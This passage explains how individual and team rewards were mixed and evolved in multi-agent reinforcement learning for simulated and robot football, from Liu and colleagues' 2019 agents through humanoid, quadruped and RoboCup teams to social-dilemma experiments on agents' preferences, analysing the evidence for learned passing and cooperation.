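The researchers trained 32 agents, each with its own network, and drew four at random for every match. They used the same Elo formula as in Capture the Flag, but with the average of teammates' ratings instead of the sum. The formula gives each team a predicted score ŝ, counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. After the match, a player's rating changes by 0.1 × (s − ŝ), where s is the actual score. The paper gives this update only for one player against another, but it would naturally extend to teams by changing both teammates' ratings by the same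 amount.

If the blue players have ratings of 1,020 and 1,000 and both red players have 1,000, blue's average is 1,010 and its predicted score is 0.514. If blue wins, each blue player gains about 0.049 points. Because teammates gain the same amount, the gap between their ratings can change only when they play with other partners. Liu and colleagues kept the changes small because luck strongly influences a single result.

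An agent became eligible for replacement after learning from 2 billion frames of play, and again after every further 400 million. The researchers then compared it with one other agent chosen at random. If its expected win rate against that agent was below 0.47, a rating gap of about 21 points, it copied the other agent's whole network. For each reward weight and learning setting, it also had a 50% chance of taking the other agent's value instead of keeping its own. Each setting then had a 10% chance of changing by 20%.

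A weight can still spread just because a strong agent happens to have it, but this is less likely than in Capture the Flag because only half of the settings are copied.

### Four rewards, three of them shared

Two of the rewards depend on goals, and the other two are shaped rewards that a player can receive at every step. The table shows each reward with the mixing weight from earlier sections applied.

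| Reward | What earns it | Equivalent mixing weight |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The player's team scores | 1 |
| Concede (a penalty) | The opponents score | 1 |
| Ball speed towards goal | The ball moves towards the centre of the opponents' goal | 1 |
| Own speed towards the ball | The player moves towards the ball | 0 |

Of the two shaped rewards, only the one for running towards the ball is individual in the sense used here. Liu and colleagues also describe the reward for ball speed as individual, but their definition doesn't depend on who kicked the ball, so both teammates receive the same amount.

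It is slightly less clear whether both teammates received the goal rewards. In the version of the game that DeepMind released, each player receives +1 when its team scores and −1 when it concedes. According to the documentation, the 2019 agents ignored this built-in reward and learned from rewards calculated from match statistics. Liu and colleagues call the goal rewards "team rewards", so they presumably gave them to both teammates too.

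The two shaped rewards also differ in how easily they can mislead a player. The reward for ball speed towards the goal adds up over time to the distance the ball has moved closer to it, so moving the ball forward five metres and back five metres earns no net reward before discounting. This is close to the form that Ng, Harada and Russell proved does not change a single agent's optimal policy, although a match can end with the ball anywhere.

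The reward for running towards the ball has no such safeguard, because moving away counts as zero instead of as a loss. A player could back off, approach again and be rewarded twice for covering the same ground, much like the bicycle rider that learned to go in circles. Both teammates can also earn this reward at the same time, which encourages them to bunch around the ball.

### A separate horizon for each reward

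Each agent learned to increase

$$J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{4}\alpha_j\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma_j^{\,t}\,r_{j,t}\Big]$$

where r_{j,t} is the amount of reward j that the player receives at step t, α_j is the weight on that reward, γ_j is its discount factor, and H is the length of the match. Population-based training adjusted all the weights and discount factors according to match results.

Each agent had a value network that predicted how much reward would follow an action. In the version with separate discounts, the network made one prediction for each of the four rewards, using that reward's discount factor. Training adjusted the policy to favour actions with a high weighted sum of these predictions.

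The discount factor has a large effect at 20 decisions per second:

| Discount factor | Value of a reward 1 second away | 5 seconds away | 20 seconds away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 36% | 0.6% | Almost nothing |
| 0.99 | 82% | 37% | 2% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 90% | 67% |

Changing the discount factors can shift a player from individual to team aims even if the reward weights stay the same. If the horizon is short for running towards the ball and long for goals, a player counts only the next second or so of the running reward but still counts a goal that its positioning might produce much later.

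Suppose a player whose teammate has the ball can either run towards it at 1 metre per second for two seconds, or move into space and raise the team's chance of scoring ten seconds later by 10 percentage points. The reward has a weight of 1 for a goal and 0.001 for each metre per second towards the ball. *Arena* (2019), which describes a toolkit for training groups of agents, used these fixed weights in the same game, but tested the trained agents only against an opponent that acted at random.

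| Discount factors | Value of running to the ball | Value of moving into space |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 for both rewards | 0.033 | 0.013 |
| 0.95 for running to the ball, 0.999 for goals | 0.017 | 0.082 |

The player chases the ball if all its rewards share one discount factor, but moves into space if each reward has its own. This scenario and its discount factors are invented, but the discount factors in the experiment evolved in the same directions. Agents came to look further ahead for rewards from goals, conceding and ball speed. Once they had learned basic movements, they considered only short-term returns from running towards the ball.

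Agents with a single discount factor, instead of separate ones, also developed somewhat longer horizons as that factor rose during training. OpenAI's researchers similarly lengthened the horizon of their Dota 2 agents, but by hand.

Adding up rewards with different discount factors can lead an agent to follow the plan it values least. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of an agent that chooses between work and play every day. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Working forever is worth 3.0 and playing forever is worth 1.0, but playing today and working from tomorrow is worth 3.2. The agent therefore plays today. It faces the same choice every day, so it ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the three plans.

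Predicting its own behaviour correctly wouldn't help the agent, because playing today earns 0.2 more than working today whatever it does later. A simulated football player could similarly keep chasing the ball and putting off positioning. Population-based training offers some protection, because agents that lose matches this way tend to be replaced, and a low weight on chasing reduces the incentive. Liu and colleagues did not test whether their players had this problem.

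### How the weights evolved

The weight on the reward for running towards the ball quickly fell relative to the other three. This fits a move from individual to team reward, since running towards the ball was the only behaviour rewarded individually.

The penalty for conceding fell towards zero early in training and recovered only towards the end. Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents first learned to score and then learned to defend as well. In Capture the Flag, by contrast, the weight on the corresponding penalty roughly doubled over training.

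A player with no penalty for conceding treats a defeat and a draw as equally bad. Suppose an all-out attack wins 50% of matches, draws 5% and loses 45%, while a careful approach wins 40%, draws 40% and loses 20%. Counting a draw as half a win, the careful approach has the higher average score, 0.60 against 0.525, and this score determines the agents' ratings. But a player rewarded only for goals would prefer the all-out attack.

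So for part of training, the agents' rewards moved away from the team's objective, even though match results drove the changes. This can happen because population-based training favours rewards that help agents learn to win, whether or not those rewards accurately measure winning. Agents that can't yet defend may learn little from a penalty for conceding, just as OpenAI's heroes at first learned little from their teammates' rewards.

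The early changes in the reward weights probably depended a lot on the agents' random starting values. Over the first 10 billion frames, a weight could go through about 20 rounds of copying but would change only about twice, and two cuts of 20% would leave it at 64% of its original value. A quick fall towards zero must therefore have happened mainly because agents that started with low weights were copied more often.

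Liu and colleagues repeated one experiment three times with different random starts, using agents without memory. The learning rate of the value network and the strength of the incentive to try varied actions evolved consistently across the runs. They argue that a setting which matters to performance should evolve in the same way each time. They don't report such consistency for any of the reward weights, so it is harder to know how closely the changes in those weights would be repeated in another run.

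### Which parts of the method helped

The researchers measured progress by playing their agents against three fixed teams from earlier training runs and calculating the expected goal difference. Because the first goal ends a match, this equals the share of matches won minus the share lost. For example, winning 50% of matches and losing 30% gives a result of 0.2.

Evolution began after 2 billion steps and quickly improved the agents. The two shaped rewards helped most at the beginning, when agents that had them soon started beating an opponent that acted at random.

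Giving the value network a memory also helped, probably because it could then account for how strong the other players seemed. Agents with this memory appear to have reached a goal difference of 0 after 22 billion steps, compared with 35 billion for agents without it. The paper lists these two numbers in the opposite order, but it implies that the agents with memory had reached 0.2 by 35 billion steps, so they must have passed 0 earlier.

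Separate discount factors had mixed results. Agents with them reached 0.2 after 15 billion steps instead of 35 billion, but ended up weaker against the fixed teams than agents with a single discount factor. They nevertheless did best in a tournament of 50,000 matches between the strongest teams from five populations:

| Rank | Rewards | Memory | Separate discounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All four | Policy and value networks | Yes |
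| 2 | All four | Value network only | Yes |
| 3 | All four | Value network only | No |
| 4 | All four | None | No |
| 5 | Goals and conceding only | None | No |

The last-place team had trained on team reward alone from the start. The team above it differed only in having the shaped rewards, so the comparison shows that these helped. But the researchers added the individual reward for running towards the ball and the shared reward for ball speed at the same time, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The shared reward might have been enough on its own, since it also gives players frequent feedback.

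None of the runs combined shaped rewards with fixed weights. Liu and colleagues write that evolution reduced the tendency of shaped rewards to produce poor strategies, but every population with shaped rewards also had evolution, so they did not observe that tendency without it.

### Teams that beat each other in a circle

The three fixed teams, called A, B and C, came from a group of ten that the researchers had trained in various ways and entered in a tournament of a million matches. The three could not be ranked from strongest to weakest.

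| Match | First team wins or draws | First team's average score, as predicted by Elo |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 59.7% | 40% |
| B against C | 71.1% | 52% |
| C against A | 65.3% | 57% |

B had the highest Elo rating in the tournament at 1,084, followed by C at 1,069, and A was fifth at 1,016. Based on these ratings, Liu and colleagues put B's expected win rate against A at 62%, although the standard Elo formula gives about 60%.

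The percentages in the middle column don't quite prove that the teams beat each other in a circle, because they include the first team's draws as well as its wins. Two equal teams that drew 20% of their matches would each win or draw 60%, which is about what A achieved against B.

Better evidence comes from Nash averaging, which the researchers used to select the three teams. It weights the teams so that no single team can beat the weighted mixture on average. In rock-paper-scissors, each move gets one-third of the weight. If one of the ten football teams had beaten all the others, it would have received all the weight. Instead, A, B and C shared it, as happens when each beats one of the others and loses to the third.

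*α-Rank* (2019) reached a similar conclusion by reanalysing results from the same ten teams. It models a population in which stronger teams keep displacing weaker ones, and ranks each team by the share of time the population would spend using it. Six of the ten teams survived in the long run, with C, A and B at the top. The results also contained many cycles, in which each team beat the next and the last beat the first.

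This affects the evolution of rewards as well as evaluation, because training used Elo to decide which agents to copy. In a circle, an agent's rating depends on which opponents are common. If most of the population plays like B, an agent that plays like A will do well, and its reward weights will spread. The same weights could die out in a population full of players like C. The evolved weights therefore suited the opponents the agents happened to meet, and might not be the best for the game in general.

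The agents with separate discounts may be an example. They had the highest Elo rating against other newly trained teams, but were not the best against A, B and C. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that their training populations were less varied than the three fixed teams.

### From chasing the ball to passing

Liu and colleagues measured how the agents' play changed during training. At first the agents learned to run towards the ball as fast as they could. The share of time that teammates spent at least five metres apart fell as both crowded around the ball. Later they ran less directly at the ball and spread out again.

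The researchers counted a pass when two teammates kicked the ball one after the other, and an interception when the next kick came from an opponent. Both rates stayed flat overall. But passes of more than 10 metres increased sharply and became as common as interceptions over the same distance, which did not increase.

These counts include accidental passes, but if a long kick were equally likely to reach any of the other three players, interceptions would be twice as common as passes. Equal numbers therefore suggest that players were aiming for their teammates, or that teammates were moving to where the ball would go. The researchers' videos repeatedly show one player crossing the ball from the side and its teammate changing direction to receive it.

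For a more controlled test, they gave one player the ball, placed both opponents in front of it in the middle of the pitch, and put its teammate on the left or the right. They compared an early version of an agent with a much later version of the same agent and counted passes and interceptions in the first five seconds. Liu and colleagues report these totals from 100 trials of each arrangement:

| Training steps | Teammate's position | Passes | Interceptions |
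|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | Left | 0 | 100 |
| 5 billion | Right | 31 | 90 |
| 80 billion | Left | 76 | 24 |
| 80 billion | Right | 56 | 27 |

The early version always tried to dribble past the opponents, wherever its teammate was, so its passes were probably accidental. The later version looked for its teammate, and in one example the two exchanged passes to get around the opponents. Across both arrangements, passes rose from 31 to 132 and interceptions fell from 190 to 51.

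The improvement is large, but it comes from a single agent. The left and right arrangements are mirror images, so the differences between them suggest the agent learned separate habits for each side instead of a general rule about passing. The paper also doesn't report whether the opponents were the same in both tests. If the opponents also improved, the comparison understates how much the agent's passing improved.

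Another test measured how much a player's choices depended on its teammate. At each step, the researchers replaced the teammate's true position in the player's observations with ten false ones and calculated how much its policy changed. They did the same for the ball and the opponents. They call the result counterfactual policy divergence:

$$D = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid o_k)\big)$$

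Here o is the true observation, o_k is the observation with the k-th false position, and π gives the probability of each action the player could take. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different two sets of probabilities are, and is zero if they are identical. A player that ignores its teammate would therefore score zero. The researchers could apply this test only to agents without memory, because a memory would still contain traces of the true position.

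The ball's position had the largest effect, which peaked early. The effect of the other players' positions began to grow after about 5 billion steps, when teammates also started to spread out. The teammate's position mattered more than either opponent's, especially between 5 and 20 billion steps.

Part of the growth could have come from the players' actions becoming less random. The policy chose each action from a bell curve, and the divergence between two bell curves with the same spread σ and centres a distance d apart is d²/(2σ²). Halving the spread therefore quadruples the divergence for the same shift in centres. The agents' incentive to vary their actions did decrease during training, but a narrower spread can't easily explain why the ball's effect peaked early while the teammate's kept growing.

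Liu and colleagues interpret the growth as evidence of cooperation. It shows that players responded more to their teammates, but a player competing with its teammate for the ball would also respond to the teammate's position.

### Did the rewards come to match the team's objective?

The claim that the agents' rewards aligned with the team's objective is a partly accurate description. The only individual reward became less important and the horizon for goals lengthened, but the penalty for conceding moved away from that objective for much of training.

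The balance also varied within a match. In videos on Liu and colleagues' project page that show the agents' predictions, the two shaped rewards made up most of the expected reward at the start of play. Once one team had a clear advantage, scoring and conceding goals dominated. A player with fixed reward weights could therefore still chase the ball in open play and put the team's result first near goal.

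It is harder to tell whether the changes in reward caused the players to cooperate, because reward weights and skill changed together over the 80 billion steps. Both teammates shared the reward for goals, so they had an incentive to pass from the beginning. The early agent may have failed to pass because its reward put too much weight on chasing the ball, or because it had not yet learned to kick accurately or judge where its teammate would be.

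The paper's appendices contain no experiment that separates the two. The population that learned only from goals scored and conceded shows what happens with pure team reward from the start, but the researchers never switched partly trained players to it. They also did not train a population with the weights fixed at their late values, or keep training one with its early weights to see whether passing would emerge anyway.

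A later experiment with fixed rewards comes closest to filling this gap. Samtani, Leiva and Ruiz-del-Solar (2021), in *Learning to Play Soccer From Scratch*, trained players for the same game in three stages: alone, one against one, and two against two. In all three, they used the same hand-written reward, which combined a team reward for goals with individual rewards for getting closer to the ball and, once a player had reached it, for the ball's progress towards the opponents' goal.

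Players trained without evolving weights also learned to pass, so evolving weights are not necessary for passing to increase. By the end of training, these players passed more than their opponents, which had learned to play one against one and couldn't take account of a teammate. As in the earlier experiment, long interceptions were more common than long passes at first, but passes later caught up.

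The results also cast doubt on two of the signs of growing cooperation that Liu and colleagues described. In their experiment, players ran less directly towards the ball and spread out as long passes became more common. But when Samtani and colleagues compared two versions of their method, the players that passed more also ran towards the ball faster, and greater distance between teammates did not go with more passing. A team can chase the ball hard and still pass well, so less chasing isn't in itself evidence of cooperation.

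However, Samtani and colleagues write that coordination between their players, trained with the fixed reward, was "not as explicit" as in the earlier work. The reward might explain the difference, but their study also used a different learning algorithm, weaker opponents and far less training.

They report training on just under 40 million interactions with the game, less than 0.1% of the earlier total. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because Liu and colleagues counted the frames each agent learned from, including reused frames, and say that the agents actually played far fewer steps.

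Samtani and colleagues also tried rewarding players only when a goal was scored or conceded. These players succeeded much less often than players given the fuller reward. Similarly, the population that Liu and colleagues trained on goals alone finished last. In both experiments the pure team reward was also the least frequent, so neither shows how well players would learn from a team reward that arrived as often as the individual one.

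## Humanoid and robot football, 2021 to 2026

DeepMind's researchers next gave their two-a-side players human-shaped bodies. The players had to learn to run and to get up after a fall before teamwork could help them. The paper, *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, first appeared in 2021, and *Science Robotics* published it in August 2022. Each player has 56 joints and chooses a target position for each joint about 33 times a second. A match still lasts 45 seconds, but after a goal, play continues with the players and ball moved to random positions.

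### Learning to move before learning to play

Training had three stages. The researchers began with an hour and three-quarters of movements recorded from people acting out football scenes, which they cut into 1,245 short clips. They trained a separate policy to imitate each clip, then a single network to reproduce all the movements. This network turns a list of 60 numbers into joint movements. It stayed fixed from then on, and the players learned to choose the numbers.

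In the second stage, players trained alone on four drills: following a moving target, dribbling, shooting, and kicking the ball to a distant spot. The researchers then trained a network to copy the best player in each drill.

In the third stage, a population of 16 agents played two-a-side football. The agents received a penalty for moving very differently from a blend of the four drill networks. Since the recorded movements and the drills taught only individual skills, any teamwork had to develop in this last stage.

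Each side in a training match consisted of two copies of the same agent, instead of two different agents as in 2019. The team's results could therefore be credited to one agent, which avoided the difficulty of rating specialists seen in Capture the Flag. But a team could no longer combine agents that had learned different jobs, so a single network had to learn both when to go for the ball and when to leave it to its teammate.

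### Who received the rewards

The players had the same four rewards as in 2019, except that only the player on each team who was closest to the ball could earn the individual reward for running towards it. Both teammates still shared the other three, for scoring, conceding and ball speed towards the opponents' goal.

The weights and discount factors again evolved according to match results. *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* doesn't list the evolved weights, so we can't calculate how much of the reward was individual. It does show how much each of the four rewards contributed to one trained player's predicted future reward during a passage of play. The individual reward for running to the ball contributed most. The reward for ball speed became important when the player kicked the ball out of its own half, and the reward for scoring did when it shot.

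This suggests that the players could cooperate without the individual reward fading. But a large share of the predicted reward doesn't necessarily mean a large weight, because a player can earn reward for running at almost every step and for a goal only occasionally.

### From crowding to passing

The researchers measured how play changed over six weeks of training. At regular intervals, the three highest-rated agents in a population played against 13 fixed opponents of varying skill. One measure, called division of labour, was

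$$1-\frac{\text{share of time with both teammates within 2 m of the ball}}{\text{share of time with at least one teammate within 2 m of the ball}}$$

A team whose players always arrive together scores 0, and a team that only ever sends one player scores 1.

Division of labour fell during the first day, as both teammates crowded around the ball. It then rose to more than 0.85, meaning that when one player was near the ball, the teammate was also there less than 15% of the time. The off-ball player often turned and ran upfield, anticipating a pass.

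| Measure | Early in training | After 80 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| Passes longer than 10 metres, as a share of all passes | Under 20% after one day | About 40% |
| Effect of the ball's position on a player's actions, compared with its teammate's position | 40 times as large after five hours | Less than 5 times as large |
| Effect of the ball's position, compared with either opponent's position | 700 times as large after five hours | Less than 10 times as large |
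| Score in a passing test, where 0.5 is no preference for the teammate's side | Below 0.5 | 0.6 |

By the end, 6% of touches were passes of at least 5 metres. Dribbling lowers this percentage because a dribbling player touches the ball many times. As in the 2019 study, the count includes accidental passes.

In the passing test, one player started with the ball deep in its own half, with a teammate on one wing and two defenders in the centre. A forward kick towards the teammate's side scored 1, one towards the other side scored 0, and any other outcome scored 0.5. An average of 0.6 therefore means that kicks to the correct side were 20 percentage points more common than kicks to the wrong side. The players had learned to favour their teammate, but far from reliably.

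The passer and receiver also came to predict more reward for scoring when the ball travelled towards the receiver's side. Over many starting positions, the correlation between the ball's direction and this prediction was between 0.2 and 0.4 for both players. It had been negative for roughly the first ten hours. The researchers suggest that uncoordinated teammates may have done better by keeping the ball away from each other.

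Another measure, off-ball scoring opportunity, comes from the analysis of human football. It is the product of the probabilities that the ball will travel to a certain place, that a teammate will control it there, and that the teammate will score from that position. It also rose during training, although the players received no reward for it. It is better evidence of useful positioning than the distance between teammates, because a player can be far from its teammate but unable to receive a pass.

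The change in the individual reward makes the rise in division of labour harder to interpret. A player earned nothing for running towards the ball while a teammate was closer, unless it overtook that teammate. The reward itself therefore gave the player farther from the ball less reason to join in. Crowding still increased at first, so the rule alone did not keep the players apart, but it may have helped them separate later. The researchers did not train players with the 2019 version of the reward for comparison.

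### Rewarding coordination directly

The researchers also tested whether players would cooperate better if rewarded for behaviour that looks like teamwork. They added two team-level rewards to the standard four. One encouraged a player to kick the ball towards its teammate, and the other encouraged the pair to spread out and control more of the pitch. They compared this method with the standard one and two others, training three populations of 16 agents with each.

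| Training method | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard: drill networks and four rewards | Highest ratings, with all three populations similarly strong |
| Standard, plus two rewards for coordination | Fairly strong, but generally worse than standard |
| Drill networks, with rewards only for scoring and conceding | Very weak: players scored goals but moved slowly and couldn't get up after falling |
| Four rewards, without drill networks | Weak and variable: in two populations the players rolled along the ground, and in the third they fell on the ball and hit it with their hands |

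The researchers compared the best agent trained with the coordination rewards to the best standard agent. Both were about equally good at running, getting up and controlling the ball, but the ball's average speed towards the opponents' goal was about 30% lower with the extra rewards. A slower advance can be worthwhile, since a sideways pass can lead to a better chance, but the lower ratings are evidence that it wasn't in this case.

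The first of the researchers' two explanations is that the rewards created conflicting incentives. Suppose a player can kick the ball at 10 metres per second, either straight towards the goal or sideways to its teammate. The standard reward for ball speed favours the kick towards the goal. If a reward for passing has the same weight, the two kicks earn the same immediate reward, even if one is more likely to lead to a goal. Two teammates could also earn the passing reward repeatedly by kicking the ball back and forth in their own half.

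The second explanation is that 16 agents were too few to search for good settings. Each reward had its own weight and discount factor, so adding two rewards meant four more settings. This raised the total from 13 to 17, including the settings for the drill networks but not others such as the learning rate. In principle, evolution could have reduced the two new weights almost to zero and recovered something close to the standard method. The teams' lower ratings suggest that it didn't.

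The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the researchers added both rewards together and didn't vary the population size. A larger population might have found weights at which the extra rewards helped, or might only have learned to ignore them.

The result is a reason for caution about rewarding passes and spacing for their own sake. It is not evidence against sharing reward between teammates, since the standard players already shared the rewards for goals and ball speed. Those players had a reason to pass when it helped their team score, and they learned to do so without any reward for passing.

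The players that learned only from goals scored and conceded had a fully shared reward, and they did much worse than the standard players. But their most obvious failure was in an individual skill, getting up from the ground. This supports the view that agents struggle to learn from goals mainly because goals are rare, whether or not teammates share the reward.

### Two robot dogs against one

The humanoid players existed only in simulation, and the researchers wrote that their results were not suitable for direct transfer to real robots. Google DeepMind's *From motor control to embodied intelligence* says that the same approach to learning movements helped a real robot dribble a ball.

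In *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams*, Su, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained two four-legged robots to attack a goal against a single defender. Earlier learned football on real legged robots had mostly been one-against-one. They first taught the robots to walk, dribble and kick. A separate network then chose either a stop command or one of these skills and one of eight directions, five times a second. Both attackers used the same network.

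The researchers trained attackers and defenders in turn. Once the attackers did well enough against a collection of past defenders, the researchers saved a copy of them and switched to training the defender. Each robot learned from the following rewards:

| Event | Weight | Individual or team |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | 1,000 | Team |
| Conceding | −1,000 | Team |
| Ball going out of play | −500 | Team |
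| Ball advancing towards the opponents' goal | 1 for position and 1 for speed | Team |
| Opponent near the ball | −5 | Team |
| Approaching the ball, if closest on the team | 0.3 | Individual |
| Being too close to another robot | −3 | Individual |
| Falling over | −5 | Individual |
| Being too close to the edge of the pitch | −0.3, and no positive rewards | Individual |

The last column follows from the reward definitions. Those marked as team rewards depend on the ball, whichever robot moved it, so teammates should receive the same amount. In terms of the mixing formula, they have a weight of 1 and the rest have a weight of 0. Goals are weighted heavily, so the total reward over a whole match is mostly team reward, although the robots could earn the smaller rewards much more often.

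Su and colleagues write that they gave no explicit reward for coordination. They gave none for passing, but two of the individual rewards encouraged the robots to divide the work. Only the robot closest to the ball gained reward by approaching it, as in DeepMind's humanoid game, and both robots lost reward if they got too close to each other.

In simulation, the trained attackers won 89.2% of 1,000 games against a defender scripted to always walk towards the ball. They won 81.9% when the defender started from a wider range of positions and 68.9% when the attackers did. The researchers don't give a comparable win rate for a lone attacker, so it is unclear how much the second robot contributed.

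They didn't count passes either, but they give examples of how the attackers used them. The same attackers passed against one defender and ran alone with the ball against another. After more training, one attacker learned to stand in the defender's way while its teammate moved behind them both with the ball. The teammate then passed forward to the blocking robot, which shot. These examples show that the attackers could adjust to a defender and take different roles within one attack, but not how often they did so.

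The robots originally had a fourth skill for stopping an incoming ball. They used it early in training and then abandoned it, because a robot had to turn towards its teammate to stop the ball and turn again to attack. It was quicker to run onto the moving ball and dribble or kick it. If cooperation had been measured by how often robots stopped a pass, it would have appeared to decline as they improved.

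Two robot attackers passed and scored against the ball-chasing defender on a real 10-by-8-metre pitch. A robot also passed to a human teammate, who scored. The robots used their own sensors and shared their positions by radio. These trials show that the learned behaviour could work outside the simulator, although a defender that always chases the ball is unusually easy to pass around.

The researchers tested which parts of their method mattered, but they did not test how to divide the reward. Robots that controlled their joints directly won 37.5% of games against a stationary opponent, compared with 98.3% for robots that chose among learned skills. Without a kick, robots in some training runs never learned to score.

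### Humanoid robots with fully shared reward

In *Multi-Robot Collaboration through Reinforcement Learning and Abstract Simulation*, Labiosa and Hanna (2025) gave two small humanoid robots a single reward that each received in full, so the mixing weight was 1. They trained the robots' decisions in a very simple simulator that represented each robot as a rectangle. On the real robots, existing software from B-Human, a leading German robot football team, handled vision and movement.

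The tests had no active opponents. Two robots had to score on an empty pitch or past a stationary robot, starting from positions chosen so that cooperation would help. The real robots scored in 50 of 60 attempts. Labiosa and Hanna also changed features of the training simulator:

| Training simulator | Goals in 30 attempts, empty pitch | Goals in 30 attempts, stationary defender |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 27 | 23 |
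| Simulated robots that moved too far at each step | 20 | 17 |
| Simulated robots of realistic size | 10 | 21 |
| No random variation when a robot pushed the ball | 13 | 4 |

The full method made the simulated robots about four times their real size. With realistic sizes, according to Labiosa and Hanna, the robots learned to play alone and never had the experiences they needed to learn teamwork. If so, even a fully shared reward doesn't produce cooperation unless the robots sometimes cooperate by chance while learning.

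This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it directly, because they measured goals and scoring time, not passes or roles. Size also affected how far the robots learned to stay from each other and from the defender. In a more realistic simulation used for further tests, realistic size did more harm with a defender than on the empty pitch, the reverse of the real-robot result.

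Without the random variation, the robots learned to push the ball instead of kicking it, and they kicked only once in all their attempts on the real pitch. A robot that rarely kicks has little chance to discover the value of a pass, whether the reward is individual or shared.

The researchers also compared their learned decisions with B-Human's hand-written ones in the more realistic simulation. The success rates were similar, averaging 88% for the trained robots and 91% for B-Human's. But in successful attempts B-Human's robots scored faster from all six starting arrangements, taking about 21 seconds on average compared with 31. Two robots trained with fully shared reward could therefore complete these tasks, but they didn't learn the quickest way to do so. Labiosa and Hanna did not try any other division of the reward.

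### Hand-written teamwork at RoboCup

Most recent learning research on humanoid football robots concerns individual skills. *SkillX* (2026) trains a real humanoid to dribble, stop the ball and shoot with a single policy. *Playing Soccer Like Humans Do* (2026) reports that its simulated robot kicked a stationary ball successfully in 98.6% of attempts when the ball was nearby and 87.0% when it was further away. Real robots kicked in the right direction almost as often as the simulated ones succeeded.

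The robot team B-Human won every football event it entered in 2026 with teamwork that people had programmed. At RoboCup, the international robot football competition, it scored 73 goals and conceded 3 in eight matches. It also played in the first 11-against-11 match between humanoid robots. *B-Human '26* (Hasselbring, Laue and colleagues, 2026) explains that the robots learned to walk, kick and stand up by reinforcement learning, but their positions, roles and passes followed written rules. Because the teamwork was not learned, no one had to decide how teammates should share a reward for cooperating.

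The program assigns robots to positions so as to minimize the longest distance any robot has to travel. For each possible pass, a robot multiplies the estimated chance that the pass will succeed by the chance that the receiver will then score. It passes if the best result is higher than its own chance of scoring. In the earlier two-player example, this rule would make player A pass.

B-Human's designers also faced the problem of two players running to the same ball. Before 2022, a robot that went for the ball gave up its position in the formation to another robot. Now it keeps that position while it plays the ball, which Hasselbring and colleagues say spreads the players out and makes passing more useful. The robots choose who goes for the ball by comparing how quickly each could reach it. They can disagree when their information differs, and the designers adjusted the rules so that two robots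 would sometimes chase the ball, because they considered that better than none going.

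## Experiments that vary the mix of rewards, 2020 to 2026

In the large game-playing systems, the mix of individual and team reward changed along with much else. From 2020, several smaller studies compared different mixes while keeping most of the training the same.

Many of these studies use social dilemmas, which are games in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but everyone does badly if all of them act that way. *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2021) gives the example of drivers, who pursue their own ends but must avoid endangering other cars. Social dilemmas have no opposing side, and an agent may do best by acting selfishly while the others cooperate. In Dota 2 or football, teammates win or lose together, so a player who acts selfishly can lose the match as a result.

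Researchers usually judge agents in these games by the group's total reward, which is also what fully shared reward trains each agent to maximize. Full sharing therefore gives agents the right goal, so if agents that share less earn a higher total, full sharing must have made the right behaviour harder to learn.

### Agents with different preferences

McKee and colleagues trained agents in two social dilemmas for groups of five. In Cleanup, players earn 1 point for each apple they pick. Apples grow only if someone cleans a nearby river, and cleaning earns nothing. In HarvestPatch, apples grow back faster when more of them are left nearby, and a patch never regrows once players have picked its last apple.

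Each agent had a social value orientation, a term from psychology for how someone prefers to divide rewards between themselves and others. If r_i is the agent's own reward and r̄_{−i} is the average reward of the other four, the actual division is the angle

$$\theta_i = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right)$$

At 0° the agent gets everything, at 45° it gets as much as the others do on average, and at 90° the others get everything. The agent learned from

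$$U_i = r_i - c\,\big|\theta_i^{*} - \theta_i\big|$$

where θ*_i is the angle it prefers and c sets how much a departure from that angle costs it.

This differs from the mixing formula because the penalty depends on how the group divides its apples, not on how many it has. Five agents with one apple each have the same angle as five agents with a hundred each, so a preferred angle can't be converted into a mixing weight.

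The researchers trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at random for each game. In uniform populations, all 30 agents preferred the same angle. In mixed populations, the preferred angles varied around an average. The table shows the group's total reward and a measure of equality that is 1 when all agents earn the same and 0 when one agent earns everything.

| Population | Preferred angle | HarvestPatch: total reward | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: total reward | Cleanup: equality |
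|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform | 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform | 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed | 45° on average | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed | 60° on average | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed | 75° on average | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The uniform altruists, at 90°, earned a lot in total but divided it very unequally. Each of the five agents aimed to leave all the reward to the others, which they couldn't all do. McKee and colleagues found that most of them held back or did the cooperative work, while a few specialized in collecting the apples. The researchers also describe the reverse problem in uniform populations, where a few agents stop pursuing their own reward and do all the cooperative work, regardless of who else is in the group. They regard both as versions of the lazy agent problem, because an agent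 with a fixed job hasn't learned to play the whole game.

McKee and colleagues conclude that variety helps agents avoid this. In HarvestPatch, the median agent earned 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Cleanup, the median agent earned 14.4 in mixed populations and 4.2 in uniform ones. But the mixed populations that did best also had a different average preference from any uniform population. The researchers trained no uniform population at 60° or 75°, so the large Cleanup total at 75° could come from variety or from agents being a little less altruistic on average than those at 90°.

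The two kinds of population can be compared directly only at 45°. At that angle, the mixed populations earned slightly more in total, but the difference in HarvestPatch was small compared with the variation between populations, and both kinds earned almost nothing in Cleanup. Comparing mixed populations with each other gives better evidence that variety helps. In HarvestPatch, among populations with a high average angle, those with a wider spread of preferences had a slightly higher median reward. The researchers found no clear effect of this kind in Cleanup.

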